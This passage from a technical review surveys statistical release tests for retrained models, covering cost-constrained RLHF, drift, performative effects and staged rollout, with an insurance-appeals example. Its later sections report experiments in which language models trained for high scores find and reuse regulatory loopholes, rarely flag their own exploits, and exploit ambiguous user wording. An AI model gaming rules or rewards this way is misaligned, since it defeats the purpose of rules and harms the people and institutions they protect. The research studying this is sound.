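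Chittepu and colleagues apply the framework to language models in their method HC-RLHF. Here g is the average score from the cost model, which rates how harmful a response is, minus a threshold τ. Training maximizes a helpfulness reward, with a KL penalty, under the constraint

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The added term makes the constraint deliberately pessimistic, to give the candidate a margin when it is tested. K depends on the sizes of the training batch and test set, with multipliers of 4 and 2 that Chittepu and colleagues chose by experiment. If the batch is the 32 responses that each processor handles at once, the constraint requires an average cost almost one standard deviation below τ. The test, with 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, requires the average cost to be only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation below τ.

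The candidate writes new responses to held-out prompts, the cost model scores them, and a t-test on the scores gives the upper bound. The test needs no importance weights, so it is equally precise however far the candidate has moved from its predecessor. An appeals developer could do the same with a model that predicts which letters win, but the guarantee would then be about predicted wins, which is much weaker than a guarantee about actual wins.

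#### Evidence from small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They measured the failure rate only for the smallest model, training it 30 times on resampled datasets of 1,000 examples with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models exceeded the threshold on a large held-out dataset.

With no failures in 30 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, so the result only just supports the promised limit of 10%. All 30 candidates passed the safety test. The experiment therefore shows that the pessimistic training produced low scores, but it doesn't show whether the test would reject a bad candidate, because there were none.

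A second experiment on Llama 3.2 3B lowered the threshold in steps and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost during training but doesn't test the model afterwards. Each result comes from a single trial with 72,000 training examples.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF meets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

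Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial cannot establish a failure rate. But the table shows a model from ordinary constrained training failing to meet a strict limit, which a release test is meant to catch.

#### What the scores mean

The proof concerns a learned cost model's scores, not actual harm, so a dangerous answer with a low score counts as safe. The threshold τ also has no fixed meaning, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model using the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the human judgments equally well, but a language model with an average cost of −5 would then fail at τ = 0 instead of passing. Safe RLHF helps anchor the zero point with extra training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

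Chittepu and colleagues also compared the two methods' Llama models without using the cost model, by asking GPT-4o mini to judge their responses to 100 new prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF response less harmful in 29. This suggests that the lower cost-model scores reflect a real reduction in harmfulness, but the evidence is still a model's judgment and carries no guarantee.

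### Improvement under a reward that nobody observes

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents POSTPI, an algorithm whose only data are preferences. The user chooses an initial policy and a confidence level 1 − δ. The probability that POSTPI returns a policy worse than the initial one, as measured by the unobserved true reward behind the preferences, is at most δ. A reward model that fits the preferences badly should therefore cause POSTPI to reject more candidates, without causing more bad releases.

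POSTPI's guarantee is closer to what a developer wants than a bound on a model's scores, and unlike HC-RLHF it compares the new policy with the old one. But inferring a reward from preferences requires an assumption about how people choose. If the people who compared the letters preferred confident prose, the guarantee would be about how confident the letters sound. Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated control tasks, and report that it reliably gave the promised guarantee. It still has to be tested on language models, where policies are far larger and preferences less consistent.

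### Testing many candidates in one search

Search methods that use language models generate dozens of candidates and use each result to improve the next, which invalidates a simple test. In *InvEvolve*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to keep a guarantee in this setting. Their language model writes short programs that calculate how much stock a shop should order. At the start of each period, the system searches for a better program, then uses the one it selects until the next period.

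Importance weights are again unnecessary, this time because the past can be replayed. If customers' demand does not depend on the ordering rule, last month's demand shows what any other rule would have cost. (Appeals do not allow this, since no log contains an insurer's answer to a letter that nobody sent.) For each candidate, InvEvolve averages the saving over a reference rule across m replays, and subtracts

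B_max √(2 ln(2N/δ)/m).

B_max is the largest possible saving or loss in one replay, and N is the maximum number of comparisons the search can make. With five baseline rules, last period's rule and ten rounds of search, N is 25. Reaching the same margin then takes nearly twice as many replays as it would with a single comparison.

A candidate becomes the new champion only if its lower bound clears two hurdles. It must beat the reference rule by at least ξ, an allowance for the difference between replayed and future demand, and beat the current champion by ξ plus a minimum improvement. If no rule qualifies, the shop uses the reference rule. Suppose that each round has a probability of at least q of producing a candidate good enough to clear both hurdles comfortably. Then J rounds produce a genuine improvement with probability at least

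1 − δ − (1 − q)^J.

With q = 0.2, ten rounds and δ = 0.05, this is 84%.

The weak point is the validity of the confidence bounds. The language model sees earlier replay results before it writes the next program, so correcting for the number of comparisons is not enough if every program is tested on the same replays. Huang and colleagues assume that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. They note that independent simulations for each evaluation would ensure this, but a shop with only one sales history cannot generate new ones. The allowance ξ must also be estimated, and an estimate that is too small weakens the guarantee without any visible sign.

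InvEvolve achieved win rates of 83% on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data against five standard ordering rules. These win rates measure how well the search works. Checking the guarantee directly would instead require measuring how often a certified rule turned out worse than its reference.

### Releasing part of the change

A pass-or-fail test wastes a candidate that is mostly good but goes too far in places. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the test data to decide how much of the change to release. They start from a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most a tolerance α, and an optimized policy π₁. The released policy caps the ratio between the two at a number β:

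π_β(y|x) ∝ min( π₁(y|x), β · π₀(y|x) ).

A very small β returns the safe policy, and a very large one returns the optimized policy. For example, with RARE as the safe policy, the candidate that uses A in 30% of appeals, B in 60% and C in 10% becomes 33% A, 67% B and 0.02% C after capping the ratio at 2 and rescaling. The cap almost eliminates the unsupported increase in C while barely affecting the well-supported change in how often A and B are used.

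To choose β, the method starts at the cautious end and raises it step by step. At each step it estimates the average loss from held-out data, weighted by w as before and with one imaginary extra case added:

( Σ w·loss + w_max · L_max ) / ( Σ w + w_max ).

The extra case has the largest possible weight and loss to allow for the unknown next case. The search stops before the first β at which the estimate exceeds α. The theorem covers the whole procedure, including this stopping rule, so the developer does not bias the estimate by picking the best-looking candidate in a separate step.

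The resulting guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, L_max − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one held-out case were different. If the loss is 1 for a lost appeal, setting α to the baseline's loss rate plus ζ turns this into a limit on regression.

This guarantee holds on average over possible test sets, so it is weaker than the one in safe policy improvement. A policy could fall below the floor for half of all test sets, as long as it did well enough for the other half. The weaker guarantee needs much less data. With 10,000 RARE appeals and β = 2, the imaginary case adds at most about 0.0002 to the estimated loss, whereas a Hoeffding margin with the same data and weights would be 0.027.

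Prinster and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of task. In the first, they filtered false claims out of medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo. This kept the share of false claims among the remaining claims at or below the chosen level, and retained at least as many true claims as the alternative methods, often far more. That experiment used a related method to set a confidence threshold and did not change the language model's policy. In the second, a learner chose which data to label, and the method kept constraint violations at the 20% target.

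The third comes closest to retraining a language model. A model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic task that imitates molecule design, where many sequences are infeasible. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A developer can accept such a tolerance when a failure only wastes a simulated evaluation, but not when it makes a patient lose an appeal.

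The theorem also assumes exact weights, which account for every order in which the data could have arrived. Calculating these over several rounds requires too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. The system samples from π_β by rejection sampling, drawing a response from one policy and keeping it with a probability that depends on the ratio. When the policies differ greatly, it may write and discard many letters before it sends one.

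### Checks that carry no guarantee

Many training systems check for progress without using these methods. In *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods update a language model from one batch of responses and never check whether the update helped. Their method, PIPO, compares the average reward of each new batch with the average over recent batches, typically the last eight. PIPO reinforces the previous update if the new batch scored higher and partly reverses it if the batch scored lower.

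PIPO's comparison of a new batch with the average of earlier ones resembles a release test, but it uses no held-out data, makes no allowance for chance and cannot stop a release. If an update changed nothing, the comparison would still come out positive about half the time. It can also come out positive after a real decline. Suppose the success rate rose by one point per batch from 40% to 47% and then fell to 45%. The average of the first eight batches is 43.5%, so PIPO would reinforce the update that caused the fall.

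When combined with GRPO, a common training algorithm, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.9% to 46.1%. The best setting reversed apparently harmful updates at only a tenth of full strength, and full-strength reversal gave 44.5%. Apparent declines are tolerable during training because the model has many more updates in which to recover, but customers would have to use whichever version was released.

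Wang and colleagues do not claim that PIPO guarantees overall improvement. In their tests on a science benchmark, adding PIPO to GRPO raised the average from 57.9% to 60.4% but lowered the chemistry score from 72.9% to 60.5%. A release test with a separate floor for chemistry would probably have kept the old model, if it had enough chemistry questions to measure the drop.

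## Releasing the model and repeating the cycle

A candidate that passes its test has beaten the baseline under the conditions that produced the test data. The guarantees so far assume that these conditions are stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same mix of outcomes after release.

### How outcomes change after release

Conditions can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose insurers gradually rewrite the ambiguous clauses that Strategy B relies on. Over ten months of logging, B's monthly win rate falls from 49.5% to 40.5%, while A's stays at 40%. B still averages 45% over the log, so in a test that pools the ten months, always using B appears to beat the RARE baseline by 3.5 points. But in the eleventh month, B's win rate is 39.5%, slightly below the baseline's 39.9%.

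People and institutions can also respond to the model, as insurers would if most appeals exploited the deadline. Researchers call such effects performative.

Finally, a model's gain can shrink between a trial and full release even if nobody changes their behavior, because more copies of the model are using the same limited resource. Suppose an insurer can review 100 appeals a month on a fast track that nobody has been using, and that appeals on the fast track win 55% of the time instead of 41.5%. A new model requests the fast track in every letter. In a trial on 1% of 10,000 monthly appeals, all 100 letters get a place, and the new model appears to raise the win rate by 13.5 points. After full release, 10,000 letters request the same 100 places, and the overall win rate rises by 0.135 points.

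*Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) says a trial should measure the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. An ordinary trial measures this only if no one's outcome depends on who else is treated, and an email marketing experiment on eBay provided evidence that this condition can fail. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) warns that testing a new road toll on a few drivers can likewise overstate the benefit of applying it to all drivers.

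*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) mentions one remedy, which is to group the people who affect each other. An appeals developer could switch one insurer at a time to the new model, which would reveal crowded queues and, given enough time, the insurer's response. But with only 40 insurers, the trial would have 40 independent units instead of thousands.

### Forecasting under drift

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) addresses the first problem with a method called SPIN. SPIN uses importance weights to estimate how the candidate would have performed in each past period, then fits a curve through these estimates and extends it to a future period. It does the same for the baseline, whose future performance is also unknown.

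SPIN uses the wild bootstrap to put an interval around each forecast. It measures the gap between each past estimate and the curve, flips the signs of these gaps at random, adds them back to the curve and makes a new forecast. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance. SPIN switches to the candidate only if the lower end of the candidate's interval is above the upper end of the baseline's, and it allows each bound half of the total failure probability. In the rewritten-clauses example, a straight line would correctly forecast 39.5% for B, and SPIN would keep the baseline.

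SPIN assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Assuming only that the environment changes slowly would not be enough. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, a shift of 0.01 in the transition probabilities could change a policy's total reward by 3.8, out of a maximum of 20.

A sudden rule change breaks the assumption. Suppose Strategy C wins steadily for two years, until a new regulation lets insurers answer late without defaulting. The old estimates lie close to a flat line, so the bootstrap has only small gaps to reshuffle. SPIN therefore gives a narrow interval around 90% just as the win rate falls sharply, and more data from before the change would make the interval even narrower.

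Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated diabetes patient and a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests varied with the seasons. The table shows how often each method did worse than the baseline on the recommender task, where the permitted rate was 5%.

| Speed of change | None | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
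| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed stationarity was most dangerous under slow drift, because faster change made its estimates so noisy that it usually kept the baseline. SPIN's error rate slightly exceeds 5% in places, and the intended rate is guaranteed only as the number of past episodes grows without limit. SPIN also reuses test data. For long texts, the importance weights would add a lot of noise to each period's estimate.

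### When the environment responds to the policy

SPIN also assumes that the model's own actions do not cause the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong when they do. A robot gets a reward of 8 a day for walking through a task and 10 for running, but running wears out its motors and lowers the later rewards for both. If each run lowers both rewards by 1%, running gives only 7.9 after 23 runs, less than the 8 the robot would get if it had always walked. Running still gives a higher reward than walking on any given day, because walking on worn motors gives 6.3, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep choosing to run.

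Their own method estimates how a policy's performance would have changed over time if that policy had been in use. It assumes that the way the environment changes is fixed. To apply it to appeals, the developer would need logs from periods when the model exploited the deadline often enough for insurers to react.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, make the environment a function of the deployed policy. Let V(π, π′) be the value of policy π in the environment that π′ brings about. A policy π is performatively stable if

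V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every π′,

so retraining on its own data gives no reason to change it. It is performatively optimal if

V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every π′,

so no other policy would do better after the world had responded to it.

These can be very different policies. Suppose a model chooses only between B, which wins 45% of appeals however often it is used, and C, which wins 0.90 − 0.90c when a share c of appeals use it. When c is 1%, C wins 89%, and retraining on that log produces a model that always uses C. Insurers then catch every attempt and the win rate falls to zero, although the model would have passed a valid test on the old log. The next retraining returns to B, insurers become less vigilant, and C would again win more often than B.

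The stable share of C is 50%, where both strategies win 45% of their appeals. The model then exploits the deadline in half its appeals but wins no more often than if it never did. The average win rate is highest, at 50.6%, when C's share is 25%. Retraining would push the share higher, though, because C would be winning 67.5% of its appeals at that point, compared with 45% for the other strategy.

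Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the training objective includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few actions. With a moderate penalty (λ = 0.9 in their notation), the share of C in the example starts at 1%, moves to about 75%, 38%, 56% and 47% with successive retraining, and settles at 50%. For multi-step problems, the required penalty grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 160,000 at γ = 0.95. A penalty that large could leave the reward with little influence on the policy.

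The proof also requires small policy changes to cause only proportionately small changes in the environment. Mandal (2026) points out in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this condition is hard to verify and fails when others respond abruptly. For example, an insurer might install an automatic deadline alert after its hundredth default.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids the assumption by choosing at random among several models, but its result concerns predictions. For multi-step decisions, Mandal shows that such mixtures can always reach a weaker, local form of stability, which weights possible improvements by how often the deployed models already visit each situation. A locally stable support agent could therefore miss a much better approach that leads to conversations it rarely has. Mandal also gives an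 example in which no mixture is stable against all alternatives.

Other work relaxes different parts of the original setup. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the convergence results beyond small tabular problems, provided the logs have good enough coverage. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) allows the environment to adjust gradually, and mentions chatbot users as an example. One of its methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining, whereas a developer that releases a new model every few hours gives users little time to adjust.

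*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for finding an optimal policy instead of a stable one. It assumes that the environment responds smoothly, every situation arises often enough, and a penalty outweighs the environment's response. The algorithm compares slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. With real users, that would mean releasing each version and waiting for people to respond.

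Stability does not imply safe policy improvement. A stable policy can be worse than the baseline the developer started with, and the policies leading up to it can be much worse.

### 1,750 releases a year

Even in a stationary world, frequent releases weaken the guarantee. Cursor's fastest pace, one release every five hours, amounts to about 1,750 releases a year. With δ = 0.05 for each release, the guarantee allows an average of about 88 regressions a year. If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being bad and still passing, the chance of at least one bad release exceeds 50% after 14 releases, or about three days.

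To keep the risk of any regression during the year to 5%, the developer can divide 0.05 by 1,750, which gives a δ of about 0.00003 per release. Hoeffding's formula then requires about 3.5 times as much data, because ln(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 10.5. For the candidate that always uses B, the test would need about 47,500 logged appeals instead of 13,600.

Those figures give the candidate only an even chance of passing. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a formula that includes β, the permitted chance of rejecting a real improvement of size μ. For paired comparisons scored between −1 and 1, it is enough to have

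n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β))².

With β = 0.1, the stricter δ requires only slightly more than twice as much data. Much of the data is needed to recognize good candidates, and the stricter δ does not increase that part.

If the developer does not know how many releases there will be, each one can have a smaller δ than the last. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use a schedule that in its basic form gives the r-th update

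δᵣ = 6δ/(π²r²).

These values add up to δ over an endless series of updates. If the total is 0.05, the first update gets 0.03 and the 1,750th gets about 0.00000001. The test for the 1,750th update needs about six times as much data as a test at δ = 0.05, and after ten years a test still needs less than eight times as much.

Sun and colleagues applied this to AI systems that run statistical tests, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 to propose ten updates in each run. The target false positive rate was 5%. Without validation, the rate reached 9.8% in a drug-comparison task and 18.3% in a product-launch task. With validation, the rates were at most 4.5% and 4.4%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the power that the best valid updates would have given. The method validates every update on newly simulated test data, which works for a statistical procedure but not for insurers' decisions.

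A strict budget also blocks good updates. Wu and colleagues calculated that a test with at most 512 comparisons has a 28.7% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 at δ = 0.05, but only a 4.6% chance at the much smaller δ that their schedule assigns to the tenth test.

The 88 regressions are an upper limit, and the actual number may be much lower. In Wu and colleagues' synthetic simulations of 40 rounds, testing every update at 5% let through at least one useless or harmful update in only 3.4% to 4.0% of runs. A shared budget cut this to 0.2% or less, but it used more data and produced worse systems. Almost all the errors it prevented were useless updates rather than harmful ones.

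Evidence from real data is mixed on whether to test a retrained model before deploying it. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, replayed 13 records of real network traffic in order and found that always deploying the retrained attack detector never did worse overall than keeping the original. In their controlled experiments, validation helped when the new model had less training data than the old one, but had no benefit on average when they had equal amounts. In cryptocurrency forecasting, *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) reports that requiring evidence from new data blocked 414 of 528 proposed replacements over 48 weeks and gave better forecasts than replacing the model on a schedule. Testing is most valuable when many candidates are no better than the current model. That may be common in training on user feedback,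 which Jackson and colleagues describe as so noisy that it takes large batches to see progress.

### Small losses that add up

A release can also perform up to ζ worse than its baseline without counting as a regression. If ζ is 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point, and each checkpoint becomes the next baseline, RARE's win rate of 0.415 could fall to zero after 415 releases, or about 86 days, without any release breaking the guarantee.

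Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared), and allowed a loss of 0.05 on either if the other improved. In one simulation, each proposal slightly lowered one measure and raised the other by half as much, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the final sensitivity, which was nearly equal to the specificity.

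| A new model must be acceptable compared with | Gradually worsening proposals | Alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved model | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| The first model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Every approved model | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| (No updates allowed) | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Comparing updates with a fixed reference prevents the slow decline, but a later model can still lose everything gained since the first release. Comparing them with every approved model avoided both problems in these simulations, but approval was slower when the proposals improved quickly. This method also did badly when the models' ranking kept changing over time, with a final sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such error control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

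In InvEvolve, Huang and colleagues compromise by letting a manager choose a new reference rule each period from a fixed family of ordering rules. The reference can then suit current demand without carrying over losses from earlier releases. A language model developer could similarly choose among a few well-studied old versions, as long as some users still received them.

### New data and repeated looks

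Sun and colleagues illustrate the danger of reusing test data with an extreme example. An updated system that copies a valid system's decisions on every stored test case would always pass the benchmark, even if it made the wrong decision on every other case.

If the developer used new data for every test, 1,750 releases at 47,500 appeals each would require 83 million appeals a year. With weekly releases and the same yearly risk, each test would need about 31,500 appeals, or 1.6 million a year. A week of training would also probably produce a larger gain than five hours, and doubling the gain cuts the data required per test to a quarter.

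Developers also often check results as they arrive and may stop when the new model is ahead. Stopping this way makes an ordinary test unreliable, but some tests remain valid however often the developer looks. Wu and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and compares the old and new models on one pair of similar cases at a time, betting a fifth of the money on the new model. A win multiplies the money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie changes nothing. If the new model is no better, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the target is 20, which takes at least 17 wins. For the yearly budget, the target is 35,000, which takes at least 58 wins.

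If the new model wins 55% of the pairs and loses the rest, betting a fifth of the money on each pair tends to shrink the total slightly in the long run, so the test will often miss a real improvement. Spreading the money over several bet sizes reduces this risk.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, designed a similar test for language model agents that edit their own instructions and tools, with one error budget for all edits. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold when the agent's changes affect the data used to judge it, and left the test for such edits out of the live software-engineering runs because it took too long.

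### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives the new model to a small share of users and increases the share if the results remain good. At a 1% share, even a model that loses every appeal lowers the overall win rate by only 0.415 percentage points. But a small share also slows testing. The live test of B against an unknown baseline needed 2,450 appeals per model, and a model with a 1% share would handle that many only after 245,000 appeals in total.

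Each stage needs its own comparison, because the advantage may shrink as the new model's share grows. In the fast-track example, the advantage is 13.5 points at 1%, 1.35 points at 10% and 0.27 points at 50%. The second stage would therefore reveal the crowded queue, but an insurer's response might take months to appear at any stage.

After release, the developer can monitor the model for a decline. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives a test that raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound based on the original error rate. The test limits the chance of a false alarm even though it rechecks the data after every case. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the approach to models that keep changing, and uses the model's uncertainty when the true outcomes are unavailable.

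This kind of alarm does not replace a release test, because a first week without an alarm may only mean that there is too little data. If insurers take three months to decide, a developer that releases every five hours will make about 440 more releases before the first outcomes arrive.

Rolling back to an old model does not undo the changes that the new model caused in its environment. Suppose a new model exploits the deadline so often that insurers install alerts that catch every attempt, and the developer then returns to the COMMON baseline. The 1% of the baseline's appeals that use Strategy C now lose, so its win rate falls from 0.4195 to 0.4105. With ζ = 0.005, the restored baseline would be below the floor set by its own earlier performance.

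## What happens when the environment contains exploitable rules

Strategy C in the appeals example exploits a loophole in the rules. It complies with the insurer's deadline as written but defeats the deadline's purpose, which is presumably to get claims decided promptly on their merits. The example assumes that the baseline sometimes uses this strategy. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models trained for a high score find such loopholes without being asked to look for them.

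### Seventy-two simulated institutions

Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a collection of test environments that give the model a role under a set of rules, in fields such as finance, health care and immigration. Thirty-two environments use real regulations without the later amendments that closed their loopholes. In another 20, they planted loopholes of types known from earlier research, such as a threshold that people can stay just below. The last 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that the model cannot rely on what it has read about real institutions.

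The trained model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the rules, the points for each outcome, the amendments made so far and an instruction to write a plan that scores well. The prompt does not mention loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It identifies which actions from a fixed list the plan involves, works out their effects from a written description of the environment, and adds up the points. The trained model never receives the list or the description.

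In each round, the model writes six plans. A plan that breaks an amendment receives no reward. Any other plan receives more reward the higher it ranks among the six, plus a bonus if it beats the best score so far. After updating the model, the system writes an amendment to close each loophole that worked and adds it to the prompt, so the model has to find a different one. The process runs for ten rounds, producing 60 plans per environment.

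A strategy needs more than a high score to count as a loophole. For the real regulations, Gemini compares each successful strategy with the amendments that Liu and colleagues removed, and records a match if the strategy exploits the gap that an amendment closed. Recall is the share of amendments that at least one strategy matches, and precision is the share of strategies that match an amendment. Gemini agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The first two annotators agreed with each other on only 83% of the pairs, and a third settled the rest.

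### The loopholes that the models found

On the real regulations, reinforcement learning reached a recall of 61.25% and a precision of 90.85%. Liu and colleagues compared it with three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. One of these, best-of-N, draws all 60 plans from the starting model at once.

| Recall | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
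| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the new amendments | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Training beat best-of-N by 7.5 percentage points on the real regulations but did worse than best-of-N in the invented worlds. Liu and colleagues explain that each invented world is built around one planted loophole, so there is little left to find after the first success.

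Memory may account for part of the recall on real regulations, because those loopholes are public and the model has probably read about some of them. Memory probably doesn't explain all of it, since every method also found more than half of the loopholes planted in the invented worlds. Broad plans also inflate recall by matching many amendments at once. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment.

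The result does not depend on one model. Four others, from the Qwen and Gemma families, reached a recall of 46% to 52% on the real regulations. Learning from one set of rules also seems to carry over to others. On the two planted sets, the best model trained only on real regulations beat models trained directly on those sets by more than 15 points.

Liu and colleagues continued training for 100 rounds in five environments. The models found between 12 and 65 different loopholes in each, although most scores peaked early. In later plans, the models often reused an old mechanism and changed only enough to comply with the latest amendment. Many amendments targeted the wording of a plan or the points it earned, which left the underlying gap open.

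### Attempts to prevent it

Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative points for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. Larger factors delayed the first loophole but barely changed the total recall.

Several changes to training were also tested as defences in three environments, which concerned insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Without a defence, average recall was 0.70. With a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, recall was between 0.67 and 0.73 and did not fall steadily as the penalty grew. The lowest recall, 0.57, came from sampling at a low temperature, which makes the plans less varied.

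The KL result is less surprising given the best-of-N result. The starting model already finds more than half of the historical loopholes, and even an infinitely strong KL penalty would only leave that model unchanged, so the penalty cannot remove this behavior.

When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It did better when a strategy raised an explicit legal or ethical issue, but often missed procedural ambiguities, the category Strategy C belongs to. Refusals did not help either, because models often refused a blunt request to hack the system but almost never refused to write a high-scoring plan that did the same thing.

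Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not claim to measure real economic damage. Both the simulator and the judge are language models that simplify how institutions work. The list of historical amendments covers only gaps that somebody noticed, so a strategy that matches no amendment could be a new loophole or a plan that would never work.

There is some evidence that the models were exploiting the rules rather than quirks of the simulator. Human annotators accepted 89.8% of the simulator's readings of the plans. When the policy model predicted which of two plans the simulator would score higher, it was right only 53.7% of the time, little better than chance. However, training can reinforce a quirk even if the model could not have predicted it.

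### What the experiment implies for the guarantee

SocioHack did not test safe policy improvement. Its models trained online, and a KL penalty differs from SPIBB, which Laroche and colleagues designed to copy the baseline policy where there are few examples. No published experiment appears to have tested SPIBB or a similar method in an environment with exploitable rules.

The best-of-N result still shows what a baseline might already contain. If 1% of the starting model's plans use a mechanism, a sample of 60 plans has a 45% chance of including it. If 0.01% of plans use it, the chance is 0.6%. The loopholes that best-of-N found therefore probably had frequencies much closer to C's in COMMON than to C's in RARE, and a log of 10,000 plans would contain many of them. A log from an ordinary product might contain fewer, because SocioHack's prompts list the points and ask for a high score.

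Models can exploit ambiguity without training on outcomes. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with the user. When the user asked for "some" of the objects, Llama 3.1 70B gave exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate multiple-choice test, it always recognized that the user wanted more than one, so it had not simply misunderstood "some".

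Most Qwen models did not behave this way and gave away more than one object, as did reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Choi and colleagues also tested tax and game rules of the form "A and B or C", which have two readings. Stronger models tended to choose whichever reading gave them the better outcome, but even the best often did not. The tax results are hard to interpret because several models treated lower tax payments as what the government would prefer.

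Models can also find loopholes when people ask for them. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, asked models to find ways to reduce US taxes, and one model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. If customers ask a deployed model for such strategies, the strategies and their results enter its log.

### Absent, rare and common loopholes

How SPIBB handles a loophole depends on how often the baseline uses it. The table shows the results for three versions of the appeals baseline with a threshold of 50, assuming that the recorded win rates equal the true ones. The first version chooses A in 70% of appeals and B in 30%, and never uses C.

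| Baseline's use of C | C appeals in a log of 10,000 | New policy's use of C | New win rate | New true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 0.01% (RARE) | 1 | 0.01% | 0.450 | 0.4499 |
| 1% (COMMON) | 100 | 100% | 0.900 | −1 |

If the baseline never uses C, SPIBB copies the baseline's zero probability for C, and the loophole stays blocked however many rounds of training follow. This works only if the developer counts C as a separate action instead of grouping it with B.

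In RARE, SPIBB neither removes nor spreads the loophole. In COMMON, C passes the threshold with 100 examples and has the highest recorded win rate, so SPIBB uses it for every appeal. The win rate rises from 0.4195 to 0.90, while the true value falls from 0.4005 to −1.

Other cautious methods might not do better. With the same penalty as in the earlier example, α = 0.001, conservative Q-learning would lower its estimate for always using C in COMMON from 0.90 to about 0.80. That is still far above its estimate for always using B, so the method would also choose C.

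#### Why the larger exploit is easier to certify

The guarantee supports C more strongly than B. By the direct argument for single responses, a threshold of 50 limits the sampling error in the estimated gain to 0.44, with 95% confidence. The recorded gain from switching to C is 0.48, so the method can guarantee a real gain of about 0.04. In RARE, the same argument could not rule out a loss from switching to B.

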